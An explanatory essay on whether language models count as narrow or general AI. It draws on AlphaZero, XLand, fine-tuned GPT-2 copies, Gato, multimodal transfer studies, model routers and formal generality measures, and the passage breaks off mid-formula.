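# Whether "narrow" can fairly describe a language model that does many tasks

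## What "narrow" and "general" mean, and how the dispute arose

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) commonly sort systems into two kinds. A narrow AI, such as a chess engine or a calculator, does one task or a small family of tasks. A general AI would handle many different sorts of tasks, roughly as a person does. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are hard to classify this way. Some people call them narrow because developers first train them only to predict the next piece of a text. Others call them general because the same model can write essays, do arithmetic, play games and describe photographs. Much of the dispute is about whether the two words should refer to what a model is trained to do or to the range of tasks it can perform.

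### Narrow AI and AGI

The futurist Ray Kurzweil gave a standard definition of narrow AI in 2005: systems that perform "particular functions" that once required human intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote him and add that a narrow system may do its one job far better than any person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's examples from 2014 fit this, since bats read sonar better than people do, calculators beat people at arithmetic, and chess programs beat them at chess. But narrow systems cannot do jobs outside their specialty. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that a self-driving car could not offer a valid move if someone held a chessboard up to its camera, and that the strongest chess program could not find its way to city hall.

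The opposite of narrow AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, describes it as a single system that does most or all of the narrow tasks "in a coordinated fashion". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says it should be able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) lists his definition among several others and rejects them all. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult, which is much less than everything humans can do collectively.

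This looseness contributed to a dispute after a research team reported in 2023 that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, showed "sparks" of AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the team and its critics largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence.

A third term, general-purpose AI, sets a lower standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of researchers that May, applies it to any system that can perform a wide range of tasks or that people can adapt to do so. This definition includes language models but excludes self-driving cars as narrow. So in current usage among safety researchers, a language model is not narrow. That usage is only a convention, and someone who thinks it rests on a mistake has no reason to accept it.

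### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. The network learns these weights, and they determine what it does. The architecture is the network's design, meaning the number and type of layers and how they connect. Most current models use an architecture called the transformer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the transformer's "attention" mechanism helps the model focus on the most relevant parts of its input. Two networks can share an architecture and still do entirely different things because their weights differ.

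Training sets a language model's weights. Developers choose a training objective, which is a quantity to improve, and an automatic procedure improves it by adjusting the weights slightly over many examples. In the first stage, the objective is accuracy in predicting the next piece of text. Given "The capital of France is", the network outputs a probability for each piece of text in its vocabulary, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make "Paris" slightly more likely. In a second stage, post-training, developers reward outputs that people prefer, or answers that a program can verify, such as the solution to a maths problem.

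"It was trained to predict text" is therefore true of the first stage but leaves out the second. It also leaves out the procedure that the finished weights carry out, because a training objective describes only what the training pushed towards. Two people can agree completely about the objective and still disagree about the procedure.

### The exchange of 2021

In *The AI we should fear is already here*, a July 2021 opinion piece in the *Washington Post*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2021) took AGI to be the point at which machines reason and perform at human or superhuman levels in most activities. He wrote that almost all progress so far had little to do with AGI and had "concentrated on narrow tasks". He added that AI involved nothing close to true reasoning, which is a separate claim because how many tasks a system can do doesn't determine whether it reasons. He was concerned about the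 harm that narrow AI was already doing, above all to employment, and ended by urging readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". In *Harms of AI* that October, Acemoglu (2021) made narrowness part of the definition, describing current AI as statistical techniques that use very large data sets to learn "narrow tasks".

The label "narrow" mattered because it helped to set aside a worry about superintelligence. The argument is that present AI is narrow and a dangerous superintelligence would have to be general, so people can stop worrying about superintelligence. The premises describe the systems of 2021 and what a superintelligence would need, but the conclusion is about systems that nobody has built yet. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the methods behind narrow systems cannot grow into general ones, and Acemoglu did not argue for it. Scott Alexander, who writes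 the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, attacked a similar inference, from present harm to no future danger, in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (2021). He compared it to saying that because climate change is already feeding hurricanes and wildfires, nobody need worry about famine in 2100. The worry about superintelligence may still be unsound, but even if present systems are narrow, that is not enough to dismiss it.

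Some of Alexander's readers then tried to supply the missing premise. Eugene Norman objected that future climate change is an acceleration of present climate change, whereas narrow AI may never lead to a superintelligence. Chris Thomas wrote that algorithms "quite literally lack the necessary components" to become a superintelligence.

Alexander replied to Thomas in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* (2021) that the distinction between narrow and general AI is "a spook". He allowed that it might be useful terminology, but said that people who treat it as a real division between two sorts of thing will end up "confused and hopeless". He thought many people picture a boring object called an algorithm that can do only one task, and an exciting one called intelligence that can do anything. They take today's AI to be the boring object and conclude that the exciting one must be very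 hard to make.

### From a parole formula to simulated worlds

Alexander supported this with a series of examples, each broader than the last. The first is a made-up formula for deciding who gets parole, c² + 2a + 99999b, where c rates the crime from 1 to 10, a is the offender's age, and b records whether the offender is black. The last coefficient is a caricature of a biased system. If b is 1 for a black offender and 0 for anyone else, a 30-year-old whose crime rates a 5 scores 100,084 if black and 85 if not. The formula can't even be called bad at chess, because it has no way to take a chess position as input.

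The next example is a program that learns the board game Go by playing itself an enormous number of times. In Alexander's words, it "started out as a learning algorithm, but ended up as a Go-playing algorithm". The resulting strategy is narrow in much the way the parole formula is, since it takes in Go positions and gives back Go moves. The algorithm that learned the strategy may be much broader.

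AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, is his example of this, and the details are worth having. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program the rules of a game and no advice on how to play it. A neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, p, and a forecast of the final result, v, where +1 is a win and −1 a loss. A search procedure uses both outputs to explore likely continuations and returns a revised set of move probabilities, π. AlphaZero plays both sides in this manner until the game ends with an actual result, z. Training then adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce this quantity:

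l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

None of the expression's three terms refers to Go. The first penalises bad forecasts of the result. The second penalises the network for proposing moves other than those the search favoured. The third, where c is now a small constant, penalises large weights.

The team used the same architecture and almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two hours, and AlphaGo Lee, an earlier DeepMind Go program, after eight hours. In 100-game matches, the fully trained versions lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program could be both general and strong.

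But Silver and colleagues also report that they trained "a separate instance" for each game. Every instance started from random weights, and the outcome was three networks with one design, each of which played one game. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) is frank about this: AlphaZero could not take up another game without repeating its training from scratch. Alexander's wording, on which DeepMind got its Go AI to try learning chess, blurs the point slightly, though his own distinction clears it up. AlphaZero's learning algorithm was fairly general, and every strategy that it learned was narrow. The learning algorithm had limits too. It could not have learned to invent rockets, as Alexander says, because rocketry is not a board game in which a program can play itself and observe its mistakes. (His statement that it could learn any board game goes further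 than the three games in the paper.)

His last example, then a week old, was *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021). The paper introduced XLand, which generates simulated 3D worlds and games to play in them. A player sees the world in the first person, receives a goal such as being near the purple cube, and earns reward while the goal is met. Goals combine a few relations (near, on, seeing, holding) with "and", "or" and "not", which yields a vast number of games. In hide and seek, for instance, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is to stay unseen. During training, the software kept picking tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that moment.

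Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The team then tested the agents on games it had kept out of training, including hide and seek and capture the flag, and they played competently with no further training. The learned strategy carried over from game to game in XLand, whereas only the learning algorithm did with AlphaZero. This is a different and in some ways more impressive kind of breadth. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks and on every task that a human could solve, but meeting the goal for a single moment was enough to earn some reward. All the games also shared the same controls and physics, their objects came in only three colours and four shapes, and the agents could do nothing outside XLand.

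Extrapolating from this, Alexander expected learning algorithms to keep broadening, from board games to video games, then to skills such as writing and art, then to whole careers, and finally to acting in the world to pursue long-term goals. He marked the writing and art stage "you are here!" to show where AI stood in 2021.

The ladder seems to weaken the idea that "algorithms" and "intelligence" are two separate kinds of thing, because it is hard to name a rung where one gives way to the other. The distinction is still meaningful, since differences of degree can be very large, and Alexander himself calls the parole formula obviously narrow. The systems also don't quite form a single ladder. The parole formula and the Go strategy are finished procedures, while AlphaZero ranks higher because of its learning algorithm, and the XLand agents because of what the finished network could do. Chilson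 and Schwitzgebel give a more general reason to doubt that one ladder could hold every system: there are many possible goals and environments, and any way of weighting them into a single scale would be arbitrary.

Later work has combined language models with game-playing agents. *SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind, presents an agent made by further training a Gemini language model on recorded gameplay. The agent holds conversations, reasons about instructions and plays a range of 3D video games, including some that were not in its gameplay data. It acts by generating text in a set format, which ordinary software converts into key presses and mouse movements. It is therefore accurate to say both that the agent just produces text and that it plays 3D games it was not trained on.

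### Three tests of generality

Someone who calls a system narrow or general could be judging it by the tasks it performs, the tasks it can learn, or the kind of process inside it.

The simplest of these criteria is the number of tasks a system performs. It covers what the system does and how well, but not how it does it. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme takes roughly this approach. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such criteria, summarises the scheme as judging an AGI by its performance and capabilities, whatever the processes behind them. However, the scheme also counts learning new skills, not just performing tasks, as a mark of a general system.

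In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that benchmark scores measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data (*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026). On this view, a system that does a thousand tasks after training on all of them has shown little, and it should be judged by how readily it learns a new one.

Under the mechanism test, whether a system is general depends on whether it has the right kind of inner process. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, objects that present models treat every problem as one of learning language patterns. He adds that a good test score cannot refute this objection, because a system could get the same score with a method that works only on that test or with one that works everywhere.

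A calculator, AlphaZero and a language model of 2026 come out differently under these tests:

| System | Tasks performed | Tasks learnable | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Arithmetic | None | Fixed procedures for arithmetic |
| AlphaZero | One game for each trained network | At least three board games, each from scratch | One search and training method for every game |
| Language model | Conversation, programming, mathematics and much else | Many, from a prompt; lasting learning is weaker | Depends on the level of description |

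The calculator is narrow in every column. AlphaZero is narrow in the tasks it performs and moderately general in the tasks it can learn. Its mechanism could be called either narrow or general, because the search method is general-purpose but the trained network that guides it applies to only one game.

Language models are hard to classify as narrow or general. They perform a broad range of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fluent conversation in numerous languages, programming, and graduate-level mathematics and science, alongside uneven performance elsewhere. Their ability to learn is more mixed. A model can pick up a new task from instructions or examples in its prompt with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning, but retaining what it has picked up is harder. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, full marks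 for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

Whether a model's mechanism counts as narrow depends on the level of description. The first stage of training has a single objective, and the network repeats more or less one basic operation, mostly matrix multiplication. Someone who considers only these facts will call the model narrow. But the trained network might have learned many different procedures for particular tasks, and someone who looks at those could call it general. Critics of the first approach reply that a brain described as neurons firing would also count as narrow.

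## When several abilities belong to one system

People who call language models general usually point out that the same system does many tasks. But "the same system" can mean several networks that share a design, one network with one set of weights, or a product with many programs inside it. A wide range of abilities is much better evidence of generality if one trained network has them all.

### Four programs behind a menu

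Suppose a company sells an app that translates French into English, plays chess, does arithmetic and writes captions for photographs. In one version, the app is a menu with four buttons, each of which starts a separate program. In the other, the company has trained a single network on all four tasks. The two versions score the same on every task, so their task breadth is equal. But the menu version is four narrow systems sold together, and adding more programs would not make any of them less narrow.

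One way to tell the two versions apart is to look for transfer, the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. The company could train one copy of the network on captions alone and another on the same captions plus French translation, then compare:

transfer = caption score after training on both − caption score after training on captions alone

If the scores are 76 and 70, transfer is +6, perhaps because both tasks involve writing English sentences. Transfer can also be negative. For the menu, transfer is always zero, because training the translation program does not change the captioning program.

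A user could also combine tasks in one request, for example by uploading a photo of a chessboard with a French note beside it and asking whether the note recommends a good move. The menu has no button for this, so a programmer would have to write code that passes results from one program to the next. The single network might be able to answer, but it could also fail, since a network can learn four tasks without being able to combine them.

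The last test is for interference, which happens when further training on one ability damages another. More chess training would change weights that the single network also uses for translation, so its translations might get worse. In the menu version, the company can retrain the chess program without changing the translations.

Some of these tests are more informative than others. Interference shows that abilities compete for the same weights, but unrelated programs can also compete for space on a disk. Positive transfer is stronger evidence that the abilities belong to one system, because the network must have learned something from one task that was useful for another. Combination probably matters most to users, but good code connecting separate programs can produce it too.

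### One design, several networks

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, shows how easily people can confuse these meanings. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of web text and released it in several sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. Hobbyists then fine-tuned copies, which means they continued the training on smaller, specialised collections of text.

The writer Gwern Branwen fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 on about three million lines of verse from Project Gutenberg. *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* describes the results as thematically consistent and sometimes a pleasure to read. They also had obvious faults. One sample describes an evening tide for several stanzas and then gets stuck on variations of "With a sorrow never still". In *Gwern's AI-Generated Poetry*, a post on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander reported that he could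 not get rhyme or metre out of GPT-2 as released, whereas Branwen's fine-tuned copy produced both.

Later in 2019, Branwen trained another copy of the smallest GPT-2 on folk tunes in ABC notation, which writes music as letters, digits and punctuation. The largest collection had 205,304 distinct tunes. The copy generated tunes that repeated and varied a theme and came to a proper ending, and ordinary software turned the text into sound. Branwen had hoped that GPT-2's earlier training on English would help it, for instance, tell a jig from a waltz, but *GPT-2 Folk Music* concludes that it was "largely useless". Every generated title that Branwen checked was copied from the training data, and a smaller network with a text encoding made for ABC would probably have done as well or better. Branwen didn't train a network from scratch for comparison, so this is only an informal estimate of how much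 the English training helped. Still, it counts against the view that GPT-2's musical ability grew out of its English.

Alexander suggested the chess version. Branwen's collaborator Shawn Presser fine-tuned GPT-2 on written records of chess games, so that predicting the next piece of text meant predicting the next move. Alexander, who seldom plays, beat it. His opening happened to resemble a standard one but wasn't identical, and GPT-2 lost its queen by giving the standard reply. In *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (Slate Star Codex, January 2020), he wondered how impressed to be that "the same AI can write poems, compose music, and play chess".

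Some of his readers objected to the phrase "the same AI". They said this copy had trained on chess games and shared only its architecture with the poetry copy. Another reader asked how much worse the same architecture would play if it were trained on chess from scratch, without the English. That is the right question, because the answer would measure how much the English training helped with chess.

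Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020), in *The Chess Transformer*, ran a larger version of the experiment, fine-tuning a GPT-2 with 774 million weights for 30,000 steps on 2.8 million games in a standard text notation. Without being given the rules, the model learned to alternate between White and Black and to play recognisable openings such as the English and the Slav Exchange. Its games averaged 67 moves, close to the average of 73 in one of the collections of human games. But about 10% of its moves were illegal, and the program that let people play against it needed a separate chess library to filter them out. It played well early in the game and worse later, when positions were less likely to resemble those in the training games. The team did not establish a strength rating for it.

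The same three researchers had already trained a different copy of GPT-2 on Go (Ciolino, Kalin and Noever, 2020, *The Go Transformer*). By mid-2020 there were copies of GPT-2 for verse, folk music, chess and Go. None of these projects showed that the chess copy could still write a poem or that the poetry copy could play Go. As trained systems, the four copies are much like the four programs behind the menu.

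They share a way of learning. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Alexander describes systems like GPT as "a blob of learning-ability" that developers can point at writing, music or art, given enough data. The GPT-2 copies support this quite well. A more recent example is DreamerV3, a game-playing and control system. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that it used one training configuration on more than 150 tasks but learned a separate model for each. As with AlphaZero, the learning method is much more general than any of the networks it produces.

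### One set of weights

Three years after the fine-tuned copies, a general text model played better chess than they did. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct the moves of a game so far and took its continuation as the next move, without training it further on chess. The model beat him and made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. Its training text presumably included many chess games, which matters for whether it had to learn anything new, but the same weights wrote English and played chess.

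The model's chess ability also seems to work differently from a conventional chess program. Carlini took positions from chess puzzles and invented bizarre but legal sequences of moves leading to them. The model solved only about half as many puzzles when it saw the bizarre history. A conventional engine would do equally well with either history, because it needs only the current position. One possible explanation is that the model treated the strange moves as a sign of weak players and predicted weak moves to match. Another is that the strange history disrupted whatever internal record of the board the model had.

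In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained a transformer called Gato on 604 tasks, including playing Atari video games, controlling simulated robots and a real robot arm, captioning images and holding conversations. Gato used the same weights, about 1.2 billion of them, for every task. The team contrasted this with the more common practice of reusing an architecture but training new weights each time.

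To make this work, the team converted everything into one kind of sequence. They split text into word pieces and images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They wrote button presses as whole numbers and rounded continuous quantities, such as the forces on a robot's joints, to one of 1,024 values. Gato then learned to predict the next item, with this quantity to reduce:

loss = −Σ m(l) · log p(s(l) | everything before s(l))

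Here s(l) is the item at position l, and p is the probability that Gato assigned to it. The factor m(l) is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else, so Gato was trained to predict those but not its observations. Developers train language models with nearly the same objective.

Most of Gato's training data came from specialist agents, each of which had learned its own task by trial and error. Gato learned to imitate them, and it could do many tasks, but usually not as well as the specialists. In tests, the team usually began by showing it a demonstration of the task, and they scored it on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the specialist's performance. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it scored above 50 on 44 of 45 tasks and above 80 on 35, but above 90 on only three. Its conversation was often superficial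 or wrong.

Interference between tasks may explain some of Gato's weaker performance. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size that the team trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato would have done better, and say they kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time. But Gato spent only about a fifth of its training on Atari, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from limited capacity and how much from less practice.

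The team tested transfer by holding back four tasks, training smaller versions of Gato on different mixtures of the other data, and then fine-tuning each on a few demonstrations of a held-back task. The results were mixed:

| Held-back task | Effect of earlier training |
|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole | Training on all the data helped most; text and images alone gave no benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Training on all the data helped most; text and images alone did harm |
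| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Text and images helped; data from the same family of 3D tasks was already enough |
| Atari boxing | A network that started from random weights seemed to do better than any pretrained one |

A robot experiment gave the clearest positive result. All of Gato's robot data showed the arm putting a red block on a blue one. The team recorded 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green and fine-tuned Gato on them, with some simulated examples mixed in. Gato then succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. So Gato's earlier training helped a lot with a closely related task, though it was sometimes useless or harmful for a distant one.

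### Games and images since Gato

*Game-TARS* (2025) points out that Gato still needed a separate action encoding for each kind of task. Newer game agents, such as SIMA 2, tend to take the screen as input and output ordinary controls. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a single model trained on 40,000 hours of gameplay video from more than 1,000 games. On games it had not seen, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. A gain of that size would raise a 30% success rate to about 46%.

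It is less clear what carries over. Luo and colleagues discuss an experiment that varied the amount of gameplay data, the variety of game worlds and the size of the model across 120 configurations. More variety helped in related worlds but did little in distant ones. Handling the controls was the skill that transferred most widely. Luo and colleagues warn that sharing a pretrained model between tasks does not alone show transfer, which seems right given Gato's boxing result.

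General-purpose models now play games too, although they are not specialized game agents. The ARC Prize Foundation tests GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on unfamiliar games that come with no instructions, so the models have to work out the rules and the goal. The same models also build games. An Anthropic engineer reports that Fable 5.2 produced the first version of a browser-based shooting game from one prompt in about eight hours. Speed is still a problem for general-purpose models. On four sets of game tests, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 52 when the game paused while it computed and 17.6 when the game kept running. A much smaller model trained on gameplay fell from about 34 to 29.5.

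Images are better for studying transfer, because researchers can add them to a language model's training and then test the model on text alone. The usual way to add them, late fusion, joins an already trained language model to a separately trained image encoder and then trains the combination further. Native training instead starts from random weights and trains on text and images together.

Late fusion can leave the two abilities largely separate. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) compared language models before and after developers added vision. The models with vision did much better on a task when it was presented as an image than as text. On the text version, they did essentially no better than the models without vision. The paper calls such a model "weakly multimodal", meaning that it can answer questions about pictures, but what it learned from pictures doesn't help it reason about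 a scene in words.

Training models on text and images from the start has produced more transfer. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of six sizes on 250 billion pieces of text, with and without additional image data. Average scores on 16 text tests were about the same with or without the images. But the models trained on images did better on text-only questions about mazes and maps, and the gap grew with model size.

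They also estimated that a model trained with 10%, 20% or 30% as much image data as text needed about 4.7%, 9.8% or 16.9% more total computation to predict text as well as a model trained only on text. These totals include the computation spent on images, so the increases don't by themselves show that the images interfered with learning text. Dividing 1.047 by 1.1 gives about 0.95, so the computation spent on text fell by about 5% with the smallest share of images and, by the same calculation, about 10% with the largest. By this estimate, the images helped slightly with text, but they saved less computation than they added. The figures come from fitted curves, so small differences shouldn't carry much weight.

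Other experiments also found that images do little for language in general. In *More Than Seeing* (2026), visual content hardly changed how well models learned pure text. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found the same, and also that text consistently helped with vision, so transfer may run mostly from text to vision. Spatial reasoning seems to be an exception. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), researchers removed a vision-related pattern of activity from trained models, which then got worse at spatial problems in text but not at logical ones. This would be hard to explain if the models used separate programs for seeing and reading.

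### One product, several parts

Despite its name, a mixture-of-experts network is much closer to the single network than to the menu. Some of its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small learned gate sends each piece of the input to a few of them. This saves computation because most of the weights are unused at any moment. The gate and the experts learn together from the same objective, and every input also passes through shared layers. Developers don't normally assign one expert to chess and another to French. The models that Wu and colleagues trained were of this type, and they still showed transfer from images to written mazes. A mixture-of-experts network is therefore one system unless tests show that its parts have come to do separate jobs.

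Other routers choose between whole models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them. The choice depends on factors such as the question's difficulty, the need for tools, and whether the user has asked the model to think hard. Smaller versions of both models took over when a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* described this design under the heading "One unified system", while the programmer Simon Willison called it a "weird hybrid that switches between different models". OpenAI said it planned to merge the abilities into a single model.

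Willison's description is more accurate about how many networks there were. But GPT-5 was still broad, because both of its main models could write, program and do mathematics, whereas each button on the menu leads to a program that does one thing. The system would have remained broad without the router. However, if one model earns the best score in mathematics and another the best score in conversation, combining those scores describes a system that may not exist as a single network.

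Tools raise a similar problem. If a user asks a language model to multiply 48,271 by 9,306, the model can write a request in a set format. Ordinary software passes the request to a calculator and inserts the answer, 449,209,926, into the text that the model is continuing. The calculator did the multiplication, while the model recognised that it was needed, wrote the request and used the result. Similarly, a language model can write a description and send it to a separate image-generating network, which draws the picture.

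Larger projects divide the work in the same way. Four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote 2,783 programs and defeated the Ender Dragon, the final opponent in the video game Minecraft, in about 27 hours. They acted through a software library of ready-made commands instead of a keyboard and mouse. In the shooting game PUBG, an AI teammate uses a language model for high-level choices and a faster control program for moving and fighting, so the language model's speed doesn't limit those actions.

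Whether a model and its tools count as one system depends on the claim being made. The tools belong in the system if the claim is about what a product can do for its users. If the claim is about whether a language model is narrow, the fair test is what the model can do without the tools, though it should still get credit for using them well, because combining them is itself a broad ability. In an app that offers tasks through a menu, a programmer has to foresee each combination of tasks, but a language model can often work out a new one from the user's request.

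Connecting parts in this way still has limits. In *Closer to AGI?*, a response to Gato, Loukides (2022) argued that a chess system able to discuss its moves would be more useful than one with 600 unrelated abilities. He wanted to ask it which alternatives it had considered and why it rejected them. A language model connected to a chess engine could report the engine's score for each alternative, but if it received only the scores, it would have to guess at the reasons. A single network could also give a false account of its own play, but the information behind the move would at least be somewhere in the network writing the explanation.

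## Measuring generality by the range of tasks performed

Counting tasks doesn't work as a measure of how broad a system is, because tasks have no natural unit. Arithmetic might be one task, or four, or a separate task for every sum. By the last way of counting, a pocket calculator that multiplies any two numbers of up to eight digits performs about ten thousand trillion tasks, even though it is a narrow system. Formal measures of breadth therefore give each task a weight and combine the scores.

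### Average performance

The simplest formal measure is an average. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn at random. For a finite list of tasks this is

generality(M) = Σ Q(t) · f(t)

where f(t) is model M's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q(t) is the probability of drawing that task. Suppose Q gives equal probability to translating French, playing chess, doing arithmetic and captioning photographs. A perfect chess engine then has a generality of 0.25, and a network that scores 0.7 on all four tasks has a generality of 0.7.

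Dhar and colleagues' main claim is that generality can be measured without assuming a hidden "intelligence". They separate three ideas that people often confuse: that a system should do well across many tasks, that some fixed list of tasks can permanently represent ability, and that good performance comes from an underlying property of the system. In their example, three engineers each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One optimises for whatever sports come up. Another concentrates on handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence", which doesn't work because the three sports make incompatible demands.

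The story makes it plausible that the first engineer can do without the other two assumptions, which is all the claim needs. It isn't evidence against an underlying property, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the third robot fails. They also find that models rank differently on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that many people treat as a test of intelligence, than on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. That is a good reason not to treat one puzzle test as a measure of everything, but an underlying property could still exist and the puzzles could measure it badly. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which a variety of AI abilities correlated strongly with the amount of computation used in pre-training, which suggests that the abilities share at least one cause.

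A bigger problem with the definition is the choice of Q. If Q gives chess a probability of 90%, a chess engine that can do nothing else has a generality of 0.9. Expected performance therefore measures breadth only if Q is broad. Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative sample of tasks", but people who disagree about whether language models are narrow are likely to disagree about what the sample should represent. Replacing the fixed list of tasks with Q still requires someone to choose which tasks count.

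### A sum over every environment

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, replace tasks with environments. An environment sends an agent observations and rewards and receives the agent's actions, so it could be a chess game, a maze or a conversation. Their measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate:

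Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here Υ(π) is the "universal intelligence" of agent π, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, scaled so that the maximum is 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Equal weights would be little use anyway, since by the no-free-lunch theorem all learners do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of complexity. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

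They justify this with Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the fifth, but 10 is the right answer on intelligence tests. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average if simple environments count for more.

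Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores near the bottom on this measure. It earns a very high reward in chess, but that environment has a small weight because it is fairly complex, and Deep Blue earns little reward in any other. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after each observation. This learner takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It would play chess very badly, but it can learn simple regularities in a great many environments.

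Adding memory raises the score. In one example, an agent earns reward only by alternating between "up" and "down". The basic learner can't discover this because its table doesn't include its previous action, but a version that remembers two steps can. In another example, the agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. A learner that looks only one step ahead mostly stays at the bottom. The formula doesn't refer to how an agent works inside, so the score measures only breadth.

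Nobody can calculate Υ for a language model, because no program can compute K in general. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments below that. An environment that tests French translation has to contain a lot of French, so its shortest program must be long and its weight in the score tiny. The tasks people have in mind when they call a language model general therefore hardly affect its score.

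The second objection is that K depends on a reference machine, which is roughly the programming language in which the shortest program is written. Legg and Hutter answer that changing the machine lengthens programs by at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for any reasonable machine. But K is an exponent in their formula, so a shift of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Whoever picks the reference machine therefore has some influence over how much each task counts.

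### Success against difficulty

Averages can also hide the pattern of a system's failures. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) describes two agents that each answer 62.5% of 24 questions correctly. The questions are in six groups. The first agent gets something right in every group, while the second fails two groups completely and so looks more specialised. But when the questions are sorted by difficulty and subject, the second agent looks more general, because it is reliable on easy questions and fails on hard ones. The first is erratic at every level of difficulty and gets every question in one subject wrong.

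Their proposal is to call an agent fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. To measure how close an agent comes to this, they plot its success rate ψ(h) against difficulty h and calculate four quantities:

capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

moment: M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality: Γ = 1/S

Capability (Ψ) is the area under the curve. The moment (M) is larger when more of the successes are at high difficulties. If an agent solves everything up to a cut-off and nothing beyond it, the average difficulty of its successes is half the cut-off. Then 2M equals Ψ², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite.

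Two systems can have the same capability but different spreads. Suppose system A solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none harder, while system B solves half of the problems at every difficulty up to 10. Both have an area of 5. For A, the moment is 5²/2 = 12.5, so the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0. For B, the moment is half of 10²/2, or 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and the generality is 0.2. This seems right, since A can solve any problem that is easy enough, while B fails to solve half of the problems even at the easiest levels.

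Dhar and colleagues use the same idea and credit the 2021 paper, but their formula for spread is different:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² · ψ(h) dh, where h̄ = M/Ψ

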